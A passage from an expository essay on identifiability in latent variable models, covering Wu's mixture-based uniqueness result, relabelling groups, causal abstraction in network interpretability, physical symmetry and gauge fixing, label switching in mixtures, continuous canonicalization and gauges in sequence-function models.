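Restricting the generator can also remove all the freedom. Suppose that x₁ depends only on z₁ and increases with it, while x₂ may depend on both latents but increases with z₂. Xi and Bloem-Reddy show that such triangular generators leave only the identity when the prior is fixed and has positive density everywhere. In the example of height and weight, using a triangular generator means deciding which measurement comes first. The answer is then unique, but the data give no reason to prefer one order over the other.

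### Unlabelled groups and generators that fold

Wu (2026), in *Beyond ICA*, obtains a uniqueness result without group labels or the assumption that the generator is continuous or injective. The latent distribution is a mixture of K Gaussians. The Gaussians correspond to the hospitals, except that nobody records which one an observation came from. The generator is piecewise affine. It divides the latent space into finitely many pieces and applies a different invertible affine map to each. Many neural networks compute functions of this type.

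For example, let f(z) = z when z is at least 0, and f(z) = −z − 1 when z is negative. This generator jumps at zero and is not injective, since z = 1 and z = −2 both give x = 1. Let the latent distribution be a mixture of two Gaussians with variance 1, one with mean 0 and weight 2/3, and the other with mean 2 and weight 1/3.

Wu's three conditions all hold here:

- Interaction contrast: no two combinations of a piece and a latent Gaussian produce the same Gaussian in the data. The first piece gives means of 0 and 2, and the second gives −1 and −3.
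- Mechanism contrast: at some boundary in the data, a single piece starts or stops contributing. Every piece needs such a boundary in the stronger version of the condition. The second piece starts alone at x = −1, and the first joins it at x = 0.
- Domain contrast: no affine map except the identity turns the latent mixture into itself. The two Gaussians cannot trade places, because their weights differ, and only the identity keeps both means where they are.

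The proof relies on a mixture of Gaussians having only one decomposition into Gaussians. The density of the data is a sum of two Gaussian curves between −1 and 0, and a sum of four above 0. Even a short stretch of the density identifies its curves. The two curves added at 0 are the whole latent mixture, transformed by the first piece's affine rule. Any other model that fits the data and satisfies the interaction contrast must also have a piece that starts at 0 and adds the same two curves. Undoing the affine rule in each model recovers that model's latent mixture, so an affine map α carries one latent mixture to the other.

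One boundary of this kind is enough to compare the latent distributions. To compare the generators, Wu repeats the step for every piece, which gives one affine map per piece. If two of these maps differed, applying one and then the inverse of the other would carry the latent mixture to itself without being the identity. The domain contrast forbids this, so the same α works everywhere. The results form a hierarchy:

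| What two models with the same data share, up to α | What this requires |
|---|---|
| The distribution of the latent variable | Interaction contrast in both models, and one boundary where a single piece starts or stops |
| The generator | In addition, such a boundary for every piece, and the domain contrast |
| The posterior, which gives the probability of each latent value once x is known | Nothing more |
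| The latent value behind each observation | In addition, an injective generator |

In the example, someone who sees x = 1 cannot tell whether z was 1 or −2. But once we use α to translate its latent values, every model that meets the conditions and fits the data gives z = 1 a probability of 87% and z = −2 a probability of 13%. This posterior is enough for many uses.

An affine map still leaves considerable freedom. With ten latent dimensions, α has 110 adjustable numbers, compared with 45 angles in factor analysis. Wu shows that α reduces to reordering, rescaling and shifting if the covariances meet a further condition, which includes the coordinates being independent within each Gaussian. The main result does not need this independence.

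The domain contrast, however, is necessary. Suppose the latent distribution is symmetric about zero, and the generator uses one rule between −1 and 1 and another elsewhere. Reversing the sign of z only between −1 and 1 changes the generator but not the distribution of the data. No single affine map connects the old generator to the new one, because z changes sign only in the inner region. Wu proves that any mixture with an affine symmetry allows such a construction.

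Such symmetries are rare, since all three conditions hold with probability 1 if the parameters of the mixture and of an unrestricted piecewise affine generator are drawn at random. For continuous generators, this is partly a conjecture. Two unlabelled Gaussians are usually enough for the domain contrast, whereas earlier methods for Gaussian latents needed more than 2d labelled groups for d dimensions, or at least 21 for ten dimensions. But Wu's theorem requires the latent and the data to have the same number of dimensions, which rules out the common case of an image with thousands of pixels and far fewer latents.

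The theorem also assumes that the distribution of the data is known exactly. With a finite sample, an almost symmetric mixture makes the true generator nearly as hard to identify as an exactly symmetric one does. In a one-dimensional example, Wu calculated that a statistical test would need 29 observations to tell the true generator from a competitor when the mixture was far from symmetric, and 29,211 when its distance from symmetry was 32 times smaller.

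## Which transformations should count as mere relabelling?

Every result so far determines a latent variable only up to some set of transformations, such as reordering and rescaling for ICA or affine maps for Wu's mixtures. The indeterminacy theorem identifies the transformations that the data cannot rule out. A modeller must still decide which transformations to treat as mere relabelling, and that decision limits how informative the resulting equivalence classes can be.

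If the group of transformations that count as relabelling is too small, equivalent solutions are treated as different. For example, if someone fits a two-factor model from ten random starting points, each run will usually end at a different rotation. The ten solutions all make the same predictions, but they count as different if only reorderings and sign changes are treated as relabelling. A group that is too large merges variables that really differ, as when grouping by symmetry put the independent coins A and B in one class.

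### Turning a line into a plane

The broadest choice counts every one-to-one map that is measurable in both directions as relabelling. Xi and Bloem-Reddy call such a map a Borel isomorphism. For continuous latents, this removes nearly every distinction a modeller might care about, including the number of latents.

A latent variable uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 can be split into two independent ones without losing information. Its decimal digits go alternately to two new numbers, so 0.314159… becomes 0.345… and 0.119…. Interleaving the digits again recovers the original. Because the digits of a uniformly distributed number are independent and equally likely to take any value, the two new numbers are also uniform and independent of each other.

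Some numbers have two decimal expansions, which is a problem for this method. For example, 0.5 equals 0.4999…. These numbers have probability zero, but we can also remove the problem entirely. We use the expansion with infinitely many non-zero digits, cut it into blocks that each end at a non-zero digit, and deal the blocks, instead of single digits, alternately to the two coordinates. The expansion 0.30072… then splits into 3, 007, 2…. This gives a one-to-one match between the points of an interval and the points of a square. To extend it to the whole line and plane, we cut the line into unit intervals and the plane into unit squares, number both lists, and pair them off.

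Anyone who accepts all such maps as relabellings can rewrite Spearman's single factor as two independent abilities, or as ten. These maps can also move nearby values far apart. For example, 0.4999 and 0.5000 become (0.49, 0.99) and (0.50, 0.00), which lie near opposite edges of the square. A continuous map with a continuous inverse could not turn one dimension into two, because removing a point disconnects a line but not a plane.

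Smaller groups preserve more:

| Maps that count as relabelling | What survives | What can change |
|---|---|---|
| Permutations of the coordinates | Distances, angles, the values themselves | Which coordinate comes first |
| Increasing (monotone) maps of each coordinate | Order and percentiles along each coordinate, independence between coordinates | Distances, averages, linear correlations |
| Rotations about the origin | Distances, angles, volumes | The axes, order along an axis, usually the independence of the coordinates |
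| Invertible affine maps | Straight lines, parallels, midpoints, ratios of volumes | Distances, angles |
| Smooth maps with smooth inverses | Number of dimensions, connectedness, holes | Straightness, midpoints, ratios of volumes |
| All measurable bijections | Information about other variables | Dimension, order, distance |

Suppose three students have abilities of 0, 1 and 2. The second is halfway between the others, and this stays true under any affine map. Cubing the abilities gives 0, 1 and 8, which preserves the ranking but not the halfway position. Whether "halfway" means anything therefore depends on which row of the table the modeller chose. Information theory does not help with this choice, because the mutual information between the latent and the data is the same under every map in the table.

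### Matching any network to any algorithm

Researchers who study how neural networks compute their answers face the same choice. One method, causal abstraction, tests whether a network implements a proposed algorithm. Suppose the task is to decide whether the statements "x₁ equals x₂" and "x₃ equals x₄" are both true or both false. A natural algorithm works out each equality and then compares the results. The researcher chooses an alignment map, a one-to-one map from the network's hidden state to a new set of coordinates, and assigns some of these coordinates to the first equality. The researcher then runs the network on one input, replaces the values of those coordinates with their values from a second input, applies the inverse map and runs the rest of the network. If the network implements the algorithm, its answer should match the algorithm's answer after the same swap. Interchange intervention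 accuracy is the share of held-out cases in which the two answers match.

The alignment map is a relabelling of the hidden states. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if it can be any bijection, every algorithm for a task matches every network, under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as they are for text.
- No two inputs produce the same hidden state in any layer.
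- In every layer, each possible output has at least one hidden state that produces it.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to lay out the steps of the algorithm.
- The network solves the task.

The theorem covers only interventions with values that actual inputs can produce. It depends heavily on the second assumption, that each input has its own hidden state. The state then identifies the input, so a sufficiently complicated alignment map can contain the algorithm itself. The third assumption ensures that the map can always point to a hidden state with the required answer.

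In the experiments, the maps were trained neural networks that are invertible by design. On the equality task, a small network with random weights reached over 80%. Sutter and colleagues also tested language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters on completing sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right answer is "Juana". Only the two largest models learned the task, but models of every size reached 100% with random weights. The networks with random weights violate the fifth assumption, so the success must come largely from the map.

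Some matches failed. An algorithm for the equality task that first copies x₁ stayed near 50% with every type of map, which Sutter and colleagues attribute to the limited capacity of their most powerful map. In the language task, the learned map failed on test sentences with names absent from training. The theorem does not guarantee success on new names, so testing for it is a useful check.

Restricting the map to rotations and reflections changes the results. In the 410-million-parameter model, the accuracy of these linear maps followed the model's own performance during training, approaching 100% only at the end. This makes the restriction attractive, but Sutter and colleagues say they cannot justify it formally. It therefore rests on an assumption about how networks encode information, and there is evidence that they store some of it non-linearly. Sutter and colleagues recommend linear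 maps when a researcher has reason to believe the relevant features are linear. Otherwise, the researcher must weigh a map's accuracy against its complexity, and Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to do so.

### When symmetry merges different physical situations

Physicists often treat two solutions of a theory as the same situation if a symmetry connects them. Belot's *Symmetry and Equivalence* (2013) asks which definition of symmetry could justify this. A simple definition counts any one-to-one map that turns solutions into solutions. But a map that swaps any two solutions and leaves the rest alone meets this definition, so all solutions would count as the same situation. Requiring the maps to be smooth makes little difference. For three bodies moving under gravity, some smooth map still connects almost any two possible histories.

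Physicists use stricter definitions. One counts only smooth changes of the theory's own variables, such as time and position, that turn solutions into solutions. This works well for many equations but fails for some of the simplest. A weight on a spring moves according to q = A cos t + B sin t. Adding cos t to the position at every time t gives another solution, so the change counts as a symmetry, even though it turns a weight at rest (A = B = 0) into one that swings forever. The heat equation has the same problem because the sum of two solutions is also a solution. Adding a suitable solution turns a bar at uniform temperature into one with heat flowing along it.

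Another definition counts maps of a system's states that preserve its energy and some geometric structure. This is too broad, because for a planet orbiting a fixed sun, these maps connect a circular orbit to a long, thin ellipse whenever the major axes are equal. It is also too narrow, because it excludes boosts, which add the same velocity to everything and which physicists usually regard as harmless. Belot posed the challenge of finding a purely formal definition that gives the right answers, but was not optimistic.

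The book chapter *Philosophy of Symmetry* answers the point about boosts by requiring that a symmetry of the states represent a symmetry of space and time. According to the chapter, boosts qualify if "moving forward in time" includes the clocks of observers moving at any constant velocity, but not if it refers only to one chosen observer's clock.

Another reply is to abandon purely formal definitions. Dasgupta argued in *Symmetry as an Epistemic Notion* (2016) that the definition must refer partly to what we can detect. A symmetry then has to preserve observations as well as laws, which rules out the map from the resting weight to the swinging one. In *On Surplus Structure Arguments* (2018), Fletcher agreed with this requirement but objected that we cannot settle what is observable before interpreting the theory. If we include every conceivable observation, almost any two models differ and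 no useful symmetries remain. Fletcher proposed revising the list of observables and the theory together. Until 1956, for example, physicists assumed that no experiment could reveal an absolute difference between left and right. Then C. S. Wu and her colleagues found such a difference in the radioactive decay of cobalt-60, and physicists stopped treating mirror reflection as an exact symmetry.

Luc, in *Arguments from scientific practice in the debate about the physical equivalence*, defended the principle that models related by a symmetry are equivalent, but only for models of entire worlds. When a model describes only part of a world, a shift in position can change how that part relates to a laboratory outside the model. A model of an entire world leaves nothing outside, so the same shift need not make a difference. Luc concluded that none of the published counterexamples refutes the principle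 for whole worlds. This offers little help with latent variables, since a model of test answers or hospital records always leaves out most of the world. Wallace (2019) is more useful for such models, arguing in *Observability, redundancy and modality for dynamical symmetry transformations* that whether a symmetry connects equivalent descriptions depends on how it extends to other systems, above all to measuring devices.

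### Testing a transformation against a task

A latent variable model also has something outside it, namely the use that someone makes of the latent values. Xi and Bloem-Reddy build their test on this. They define a task as a procedure that takes a fitted model θ and data x, selects some latent values s(θ, x), and computes an output t. The task is identifiable if

t(θ, x, s(θ, x)) = t(Aθ, x, s(Aθ, x))

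for every indeterminacy transformation A that applies to θ, where Aθ is the same model with its latent space transformed by A. In factor analysis, this means that a modeller can ignore rotations and reflections if the output is constant on each orbit.

One laboratory fits a model with the factors from the earlier example, verbal ability z₁ and mathematical ability z₂. A second laboratory fits the rotated version, with factors g = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and m = (z₂ − z₁)/√2.

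**Rotating the latents need not affect classification.** Each laboratory learns a linear rule for predicting which students will pass a course, using the same past records. The first predicts a pass if 0.6z₁ + 0.8z₂ is greater than 1. If the learning method treats all directions alike, the second finds the same boundary in its own coordinates, 0.99g + 0.14m greater than 1. A student with z₁ = z₂ = 1 has g = 1.41 and m = 0, and scores 1.4 under both rules, because rotating the latents and the weights together leaves the weighted sum unchanged. Khemakhem and colleagues also point out that a classifier may be unaffected by this kind of ambiguity. However, each laboratory has to learn its own rule. If the second copied the weights 0.6 and 0.8, the same student would score 0.85 and be wrongly predicted to fail. A decision tree that splits on one coordinate at a time could also give different answers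 in the two laboratories.

**Rotation changes the effect of shifting a latent.** Researchers often raise one latent by a fixed amount and generate new data to find out what that latent controls. Starting from the same student, the first laboratory raises its first latent by 1 and gets z₁ = 2, z₂ = 1, a student with better verbal skills. The second raises its first latent by 1 and gets g = 2.41, m = 0. In the first laboratory's coordinates, this student has z₁ = z₂ = 1.71 and is better at both subjects. The predicted test scores differ, although the two models fit the original data equally well. Xi and Bloem-Reddy show that for the results to agree for every student and for shifts of any size along any axis, the latent spaces can differ only by a translation, which rules out rotations.

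Whether rotating the latents does more harm than stretching each coordinate separately depends on the task. Some methods for finding the direction of cause and effect fit a model with independent latents and then test whether an observable is independent of one of them. Suppose x₁ = z₁ and x₂ = x₁ + z₂, so that x₁ influences x₂ and is independent of z₂. Stretching or cubing z₂ does not affect this independence. But if a 45-degree rotation replaces z₂ with (z₂ − z₁)/√2, the new latent has a correlation of −0.71 with x₁ when z₁ and z₂ have equal variances, and the test fails. Linear classification works equally well after a rotation, but cubing each coordinate can bend a straight boundary into a curve that no linear rule can match.

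### Does sameness then depend on purpose?

One might object that whether two latents are the same should not depend on how someone plans to use them. If it does, the two laboratories have the same latent variable when they classify students and different ones when they shift abilities. In *Redundant Epistemic Symmetries*, Read and Møller-Nielsen raise the related worry that defining symmetry by what we can detect makes it redundant as a tool for drawing conclusions about what a theory describes. Similarly, someone who already knows which differences matter for a task might not need the equivalence classes at all.

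The modeller's choice of allowed priors and generators fixes the set of models that make the same predictions. The task cannot change this set and only determines whether the differences within it affect the output. The equivalence classes also help to check this. There are infinitely many equally good factor models, so no one could compare their outputs one by one. Knowing that they differ only by rotations and reflections reduces the comparison to a short calculation, like the one for the weighted sum.

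This reply is convincing for a fixed model, but part of the objection still applies to the choice of model. A modeller has to choose which priors and generators to allow, and allowing more of them usually produces larger classes. The experiments with random networks show how bad the results can be when the modeller allows too many. The purpose can also be unknown, as when a researcher publishes latent values for others to use. It is then safest to assume that as few transformations as possible are harmless. Only a model whose only indeterminacy is the identity passes the test for every task, and getting one requires the stronger assumptions described earlier, such as fixed priors with data from several hospitals.

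## What does fixing a gauge involve, and where does it fail?

Once a modeller has decided which transformations count as relabelling, it is often convenient to pick one latent variable from each class and work with that. Physicists call this gauge fixing when they do it with the potentials of electromagnetism.

### Choosing one electromagnetic potential

Instruments respond to the electric field E and the magnetic field B. For calculations, physicists often use potentials instead, which assign a number φ and a vector A to every point in space and time. The fields follow from the potentials:

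B = ∇ × A and E = −∇φ − ∂A/∂t.

Many potentials give the same fields. If χ is any smooth function of position and time, adding ∇χ to A and subtracting ∂χ/∂t from φ leaves E and B unchanged. This is called gauge freedom, and the potentials reachable in this way from a given pair (φ, A) form its orbit.

Posfai, McCandlish and Kinney (2025), in *Symmetry, gauge freedoms, and the interpretability of sequence-function relationships*, explain why physicists accept this redundancy. The laws of electromagnetism are the same for all observers moving at constant velocity. This is obvious when the equations contain the potentials, but hard to see when they contain the fields, which change in complicated ways from one observer to another. However, no measurement can determine which potential is the right one.

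A gauge condition is meant to select one potential from each orbit. The Coulomb gauge, for example, requires ∇·A = 0. Any such condition has to meet two requirements:

- Every orbit contains at least one potential that satisfies the condition. Otherwise some fields have no representative.
- No orbit contains more than one. Otherwise some freedom remains.

The Coulomb gauge meets the first requirement because ∇²χ = −∇·A has a solution χ for any well-behaved A, and adding ∇χ to A makes the divergence zero. It meets the second only if the potentials must also go to zero at large distances. Without that rule, for example, the potentials (0, bx, 0) and (−by, 0, 0) both satisfy the Coulomb condition and give the same uniform magnetic field of strength b along the z-axis. They differ by the gradient of bxy. The freedom that a gauge condition leaves is called residual freedom.

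### Gauge conditions in statistics

Statisticians impose similar conditions on latent variable models, usually under the name of identifiability constraints.

| Model | What the data leave open | Condition | Residual freedom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian mixture | Group numbers | Number the groups in order of their means | None, unless two means are equal |
| Factor analysis | Rotation and reflection | Triangular loadings, positive diagonal | None, unless a diagonal entry is zero |
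| Factor analysis | Rotation and reflection | Varimax | Order and signs of the factors |
| Small neural network | Scale and order of the neurons | Weights of length 1 | Order of the neurons |

In factor analysis, a loading is how strongly a test responds to a factor. If the loadings are triangular, the first test responds only to the first factor, the second test only to the first two, and so on. Suppose the first test is vocabulary, with loadings of 0.8 and 0, and the second is arithmetic, with loadings of 0.4 and 0.6. The second factor is then whatever arithmetic requires beyond vocabulary. If arithmetic comes first, the same model has loadings of 0.72 and 0 for arithmetic and 0.44 and 0.67 for vocabulary, and the second factor is whatever vocabulary requires beyond arithmetic. As in the earlier example of height and weight, the meaning of the factors depends on the order of the measurements.

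Varimax does not depend on that order. It maximizes the variance of the squared loadings within each factor, summed over the factors, which tends to give each factor a few large loadings and many small ones. Squaring removes the signs, and the sum is the same in any order, so varimax does not determine the signs or order of the factors. Occasionally it does not determine the rotation either. For example, if five tests have loading vectors of equal length, evenly spaced around a circle, every rotation gets the same score.

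### Residual freedom in a small neural network

Dong and Cheng (2026), in *Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks*, study networks with a single hidden layer, which compute

f(x) = Σ aᵢ σ(wᵢ·x), summed over the hidden neurons.

Here wᵢ is the vector of incoming weights of neuron i, and aᵢ is its outgoing weight. A common choice of σ leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. With this σ, multiplying wᵢ by a positive number and dividing aᵢ by the same number does not change the output. For example, a neuron with w = (3, 4) and a = 2 gives the same output as one with w = (0.6, 0.8) and a = 10.

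We can remove this freedom by requiring every wᵢ to have length 1, which selects the second version. But the neurons can still be in any order, because a sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms. A network with ten hidden neurons therefore has as many equivalent versions as a mixture with ten groups. Sorting the neurons by outgoing weight would leave only one version, provided no two outgoing weights are equal.

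Even then, the conditions fail for some networks. If w is zero, no rescaling can give it length 1, so the orbit has no representative. If a is zero, the neuron contributes nothing, and w can point in any direction without changing the output. If two neurons have the same w, only the sum of their outgoing weights matters, so weights of 10 and 0 give the same function as 4 and 6, but no rescaling or reordering turns one pair into the other. Dong and Cheng exclude such cases and analyse only networks where the symmetries account for every small change that preserves the function.

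### Label switching

In mixture models, ignoring the symmetry can make the results useless. Suppose some measurements form two clear groups of equal size, one around 0 and the other around 4. A Bayesian analysis uses the data to update a prior distribution for the two means, μ₁ and μ₂, to a posterior distribution. If the prior treats the groups alike, so does the posterior. It gives a probability of one half to μ₁ being near 0 and μ₂ near 4, and one half to the reverse. The posterior means of μ₁ and μ₂ are therefore both 2, although there may be hardly any measurements near 2. Each measurement also has a probability of exactly one half of belonging to group 1.

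Stephens (2000), in *Dealing with label switching in mixture models*, wrote that summaries of this kind often lead to "nonsensical answers". Jasra, Holmes and Stephens (2005), in *Markov Chain Monte Carlo Methods and the Label Switching Problem*, showed this with measurements of 1,000 crabs. The zoologist W. F. R. Weldon suspected that the crabs came from two new subspecies, and Karl Pearson fitted a mixture of two Gaussians to the measurements in 1894. In a Bayesian version, both groups had the same posterior mean, and every crab had a probability close to one half of belonging to group 1. The posterior still contained information about the two groups, in two separate peaks, but averaging over the peaks hid it.

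The label-switching problem takes its name from the simulations that statisticians use to explore a posterior, in which the labels can switch from one random draw of the parameters to the next. An analyst may not notice the problem if the simulation explores the posterior poorly. Jasra and colleagues simulated 100 measurements from four well-separated groups and ran a standard method, the Gibbs sampler, for 150,000 steps. The estimated means looked sensible, but only because the sampler had stayed in one of the 24 possible labellings. A better sampler reached 22 of them. Jasra and colleagues therefore treat label switching as a minimum requirement for convergence. Label switching also interferes with other convergence checks, including those in the statistics software Stan, because they rely on posterior means.

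The obvious solution is to require μ₁ < μ₂. In the example with groups around 0 and 4, this correctly gives posterior means of about 0 and 4.

It works less well when the means are close. Suppose one group is narrow, with a standard deviation of 1, and the other is wide, with a standard deviation of 5. The data place the narrow group's mean at about 0 and the wide group's at about 1, but each of these is uncertain, with a standard error of 1. If the errors are independent and Gaussian, the narrow group has the higher mean in 24% of the draws. The ordering constraint then swaps the two groups' labels:

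| | Mean of group 1 | Mean of group 2 | Spread of group 1 | Spread of group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching groups by spread | 0 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Requiring μ₁ < μ₂ | −0.20 | 1.20 | 1.96 | 4.04 |

The constraint exaggerates the difference between the means and blurs the difference between the spreads. It picks exactly one labelling for every draw, so it meets both requirements for a gauge condition, but the draws it puts under one label describe different groups.

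The same thing happened in an analysis of the speeds of 82 galaxies. Jasra and colleagues fitted six groups and compared an ordering constraint with a relabelling algorithm, which matches the groups from draw to draw. These are the estimated means, in thousands of kilometres per second:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering constraint | 8.07 | 16.46 | 19.90 | 22.21 | 25.62 | 34.84 |
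| Relabelling algorithm | 9.71 | 19.01 | 19.88 | 22.71 | 22.86 | 32.92 |

The algorithm gives groups 2 and 3 almost the same mean, and likewise groups 4 and 5. The constraint moves the means in each pair further apart.

Ordering by another quantity may give better or worse results. A reader who wrote to the statistics blog Xi'an (2010) got much better results ordering the groups by mean than by size. When each measurement has several coordinates, a modeller also has to choose which one to order by. Groups centred at (0, 0) and (0, 10) are far apart, but ordering them by their first coordinate is no better than chance. Jasra and colleagues call it "almost impossible" to find suitable constraints for such data.

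Stephens proposed relabelling algorithms as an alternative. One version works as follows:

1. Start with a table that gives each observation's probability of belonging to each group.
2. For each draw, choose the labelling whose probabilities are closest to the table.
3. Replace the table with the average over the relabelled draws.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until nothing changes.

The result can depend on the starting table, so one has to try several. For the crabs, the algorithm ended up with the labelling μ₁ < μ₂ and assigned the crabs to groups with far less uncertainty. Jasra and colleagues regard the method as an automatic way of finding a constraint. This seems right, since the algorithm still keeps one labelling per draw, but the data now help determine which one. The software package *label.switching* (2015) offers eight relabelling methods, including the ordering constraint.

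### Why a continuous choice can be impossible

The two requirements on a gauge condition apply to each orbit separately. It is also useful if a small change in the model changes the representative only slightly, but sometimes no gauge condition can achieve this.

Suppose a factor affects two tests, and its loadings form an arrow v = (v₁, v₂) of length 1. Reversing the sign of the factor turns v into −v, so each orbit is a pair {v, −v}. A natural condition is that the first loading must be positive, or the second if the first is zero. This selects exactly one arrow from every pair. But a change of 0.02 in the first loading can reverse the sign of the second, because the condition leaves (0.01, 1) as it is and replaces (−0.01, 1) with (0.01, −1).

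Every other rule has such a jump somewhere. A rule multiplies each arrow v by a sign s(v), either 1 or −1. If the chosen arrow changes continuously as v goes round the circle, s(v) cannot jump between 1 and −1, so it must be the same everywhere. But v and −v belong to the same pair and must lead to the same choice, so s(−v) = −s(v), which is a contradiction. For example, if an arrow turns from east through north to west, a continuous choice ends up pointing opposite to its starting direction. But east and west form a single pair, for which the rule allows only one choice.

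The same sign flip causes no trouble on the number line. The rule "take the non-negative number" is continuous because the only way from 3 to −3 is through 0, where a number and its negative are equal.

In *Equivariant Frames and the Impossibility of Continuous Canonicalization*, Dym, Lawrence and Siegel (2024) define a canonicalisation as a function that sends all members of an orbit to the same member of that orbit. They prove that no continuous canonicalisation exists for several groups, including sign flips of two or more numbers, as in the example, and rotations of two or more points in a plane around a fixed centre. There is also no continuous way to put points in order when they have two or more coordinates, although a list of numbers can be sorted continuously.

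The argument about arrows also shows that no continuous rule can number the points in every pair of distinct points in a plane. Let v be the arrow from the first point to the second. Exchanging the points reverses v. If the points circle each other through half a turn, they end up in each other's places. The pair is the same as before, but a numbering that follows the points continuously ends up reversed.

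This explains part of the trouble with label switching. Even when the data are one-dimensional, a Gaussian group has both a mean and a spread, so it is a point in a plane, and any rule for numbering two such groups must jump somewhere. Ordering by mean jumps when the means cross, so it mixed up the narrow group and the wide one. Matching by spread would jump when the spreads cross, but in the example they were far apart.

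Physicists met the same obstacle in the theories of the weak and strong nuclear forces. The equation for χ is linear in electromagnetism, which makes its solutions easy to count, but it is nonlinear for the nuclear forces. Vladimir Gribov showed in 1978 that the Coulomb condition then meets some orbits more than once. In the same year, Isadore Singer proved that if space-time is replaced by a four-dimensional sphere, no continuous rule selects exactly one potential from each orbit. The extra solutions involve strong fields, so calculations with weak fields can usually ignore them.

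A rule can also be unable to choose a representative from even a single orbit if it has to respect a second symmetry. *A Canonicalization Perspective on Invariant and Equivariant Learning* (2024) discusses this for eigenvectors, lists of numbers that some neural networks use to describe the position of each node in a graph. An eigenvector's sign is arbitrary. For a graph of two connected nodes, one eigenvector is (1, −1), and reversing its sign has the same effect as swapping the nodes. A rule that ignores the names of the nodes therefore cannot choose between (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The paper's solution is to keep a set of canonical forms in such cases, rather than a single one.

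### Averaging over several representatives

To avoid the jumps, Dym and colleagues propose averaging the predictions from several representatives instead of choosing one. The weights in the average depend on the input, and each representative's weight falls to zero where that representative would jump.

In the example of the two loadings, one rule makes the first loading positive and another makes the second positive. We can average their results, with weights proportional to the absolute values of v₁ and v₂. For (−0.01, 1), the first rule gives (0.01, −1) with a weight of 1%, and the second gives (−0.01, 1) with a weight of 99%. The first rule's result still changes sign when v₁ passes through zero, but its weight is zero there, so the average does not jump.

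For points in a plane, the method sorts the points along several directions and gives little weight to any direction along which two points nearly tie. A hundred distinct points need at most 198 directions. Without weights, a continuous average would have to include all 100! orderings.

Dym and colleagues tested the method on handwritten digits. They turned each digit into 100 points in random order, and a small neural network then had to recognise the digit.

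| How the network handled the order of the points | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ignored the problem | 25.5% |
| Sorted the points from left to right | 85.6% |
| Weighted average, one sampled ordering | 74.2% to 75.5% |
| Weighted average, 25 sampled orderings | 88.4% to 88.7% |
| Average over all orderings, estimated from 25 | 22.6% |

Most of the improvement came from sorting, even though sorting is discontinuous. Weighted averaging added another three percentage points, but the network had to process each digit 25 times, which is why discontinuous rules remain in use. *Generative Modeling with Orbit-Space Particle Flow Matching* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) trains a network to generate three-dimensional shapes made of particles. The particles are numbered along a curve that winds through space, so that particle 17, say, is always in roughly the same region. This makes the network's task easier,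 although the theorem on reordering implies that the numbering must change abruptly for some arrangements.

Averaging produces a continuous prediction, but it doesn't choose a representative, which many users of latent variables need. For example, a psychologist who wants to publish a single table of loadings still has to choose a sign for each factor.

### One protein in several gauges

Biologists fix gauges in models that predict the activity of a DNA or protein sequence from its letters. In the simplest example, from *Gaugefixer* (Martí-Gómez, McCandlish and Kinney, 2026), a sequence has one position with two possible letters, A and B. The predicted activity is a constant θ₀ plus the letter's contribution, θ_A or θ_B. If A has an activity of 0 and B has an activity of 2, the parameters (θ₀, θ_A, θ_B) can be (z, −z, 2 − z) for any number z, so the orbit is a straight line.

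| Gauge condition | θ₀ | θ_A | θ_B | What the parameters describe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-sum: θ_A + θ_B = 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 | Differences from the average |
| Wild-type A: θ_A = 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | The effect of changing A to B |
| Wild-type B: θ_B = 0 | 2 | −2 | 0 | The effect of changing B to A |
| Smallest sum of all three squares | 0.67 | −0.67 | 1.33 | No simple quantity |

The difference θ_B − θ_A is 2 in every row, so it is invariant. But θ_A is zero in one gauge and −2 in another, so whether A "has an effect" depends on the gauge.

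These models have no counterpart to Gribov's problem. Each orbit is a line, a plane or a flat space of higher dimension, so it has exactly one point closest to the origin. Choosing that point meets both requirements and is continuous. *Beyond position weight matrices* (2013) used this method for proteins that bind to DNA, and showed that minimising the sum of the squares of the letters' contributions at each position gives the zero-sum gauge. Modellers often penalise large parameters when fitting a model, which also fixes a gauge. But Posfai, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Gauge fixing for sequence-function relationships*, point out that this penalty changes the model's predictions, whereas gauge fixing alone does not.

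Posfai and colleagues applied several gauges to a model of GB1, part of a bacterial protein that binds to antibodies. An earlier experiment had varied four positions in GB1 and measured nearly all of the 160,000 possible combinations of amino acids. The model has a constant, 80 contributions from single amino acids and 2,400 from pairs. Of these 2,481 parameters, 238 are redundant.

In the zero-sum gauge, the constant is −4.68, the average log2 activity of all the sequences. The natural sequence has a log2 activity of −0.21, which is 4.47 above the average. Single amino acids account for 2.32 of this difference and pairs for the other 2.15, so in this gauge almost half of the natural sequence's advantage is attributed to interactions. In the wild-type gauge, the constant is the log2 activity of the natural sequence itself, and the contributions from its amino acids and pairs are all zero.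 Both gauges give the same predictions, but the zero-sum gauge compares the natural sequence with an average one, while the wild-type gauge measures the effects of changing it.

Other gauges describe particular families of sequences. One family has leucine or phenylalanine at position 41 and glycine at position 54. In the gauge for this family, changing position 41 to something else lowers activity by 3.39 on average, and changing position 54 lowers it by 3.75. The pair term for changing both is +2.85 on average, so the two changes together lower activity by much less than the sum of their separate effects. The first change already destroys most of the protein's function, so the second has little further effect.

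The choice of gauge affects predictions once someone simplifies the model. Posfai and colleagues removed all the pair terms, which left a different simple model in each gauge. Each model was more accurate than the others on the family of sequences used to define its gauge. A modeller who drops small parameters should therefore first choose a gauge that suits the model's intended use.

### Where the comparison with physics stops

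Sequence models and electromagnetism use redundancy for a similar reason. Giving a sequence model fewer parameters can remove its gauge freedom, but Posfai and colleagues show in the companion paper that the remaining parameters may not describe the effects of particular letters. In a model with three letters and two parameters per position, exchanging the names of the letters A and C turns θ₂ into θ₂ − θ₁, so θ₂ cannot be the effect of any one letter. In the redundant version, exchanging the names exchanges the two letters' parameters. Posfai and colleagues conjecture that every non-trivial model whose parameters describe the effects of particular letters must have gauge freedoms.

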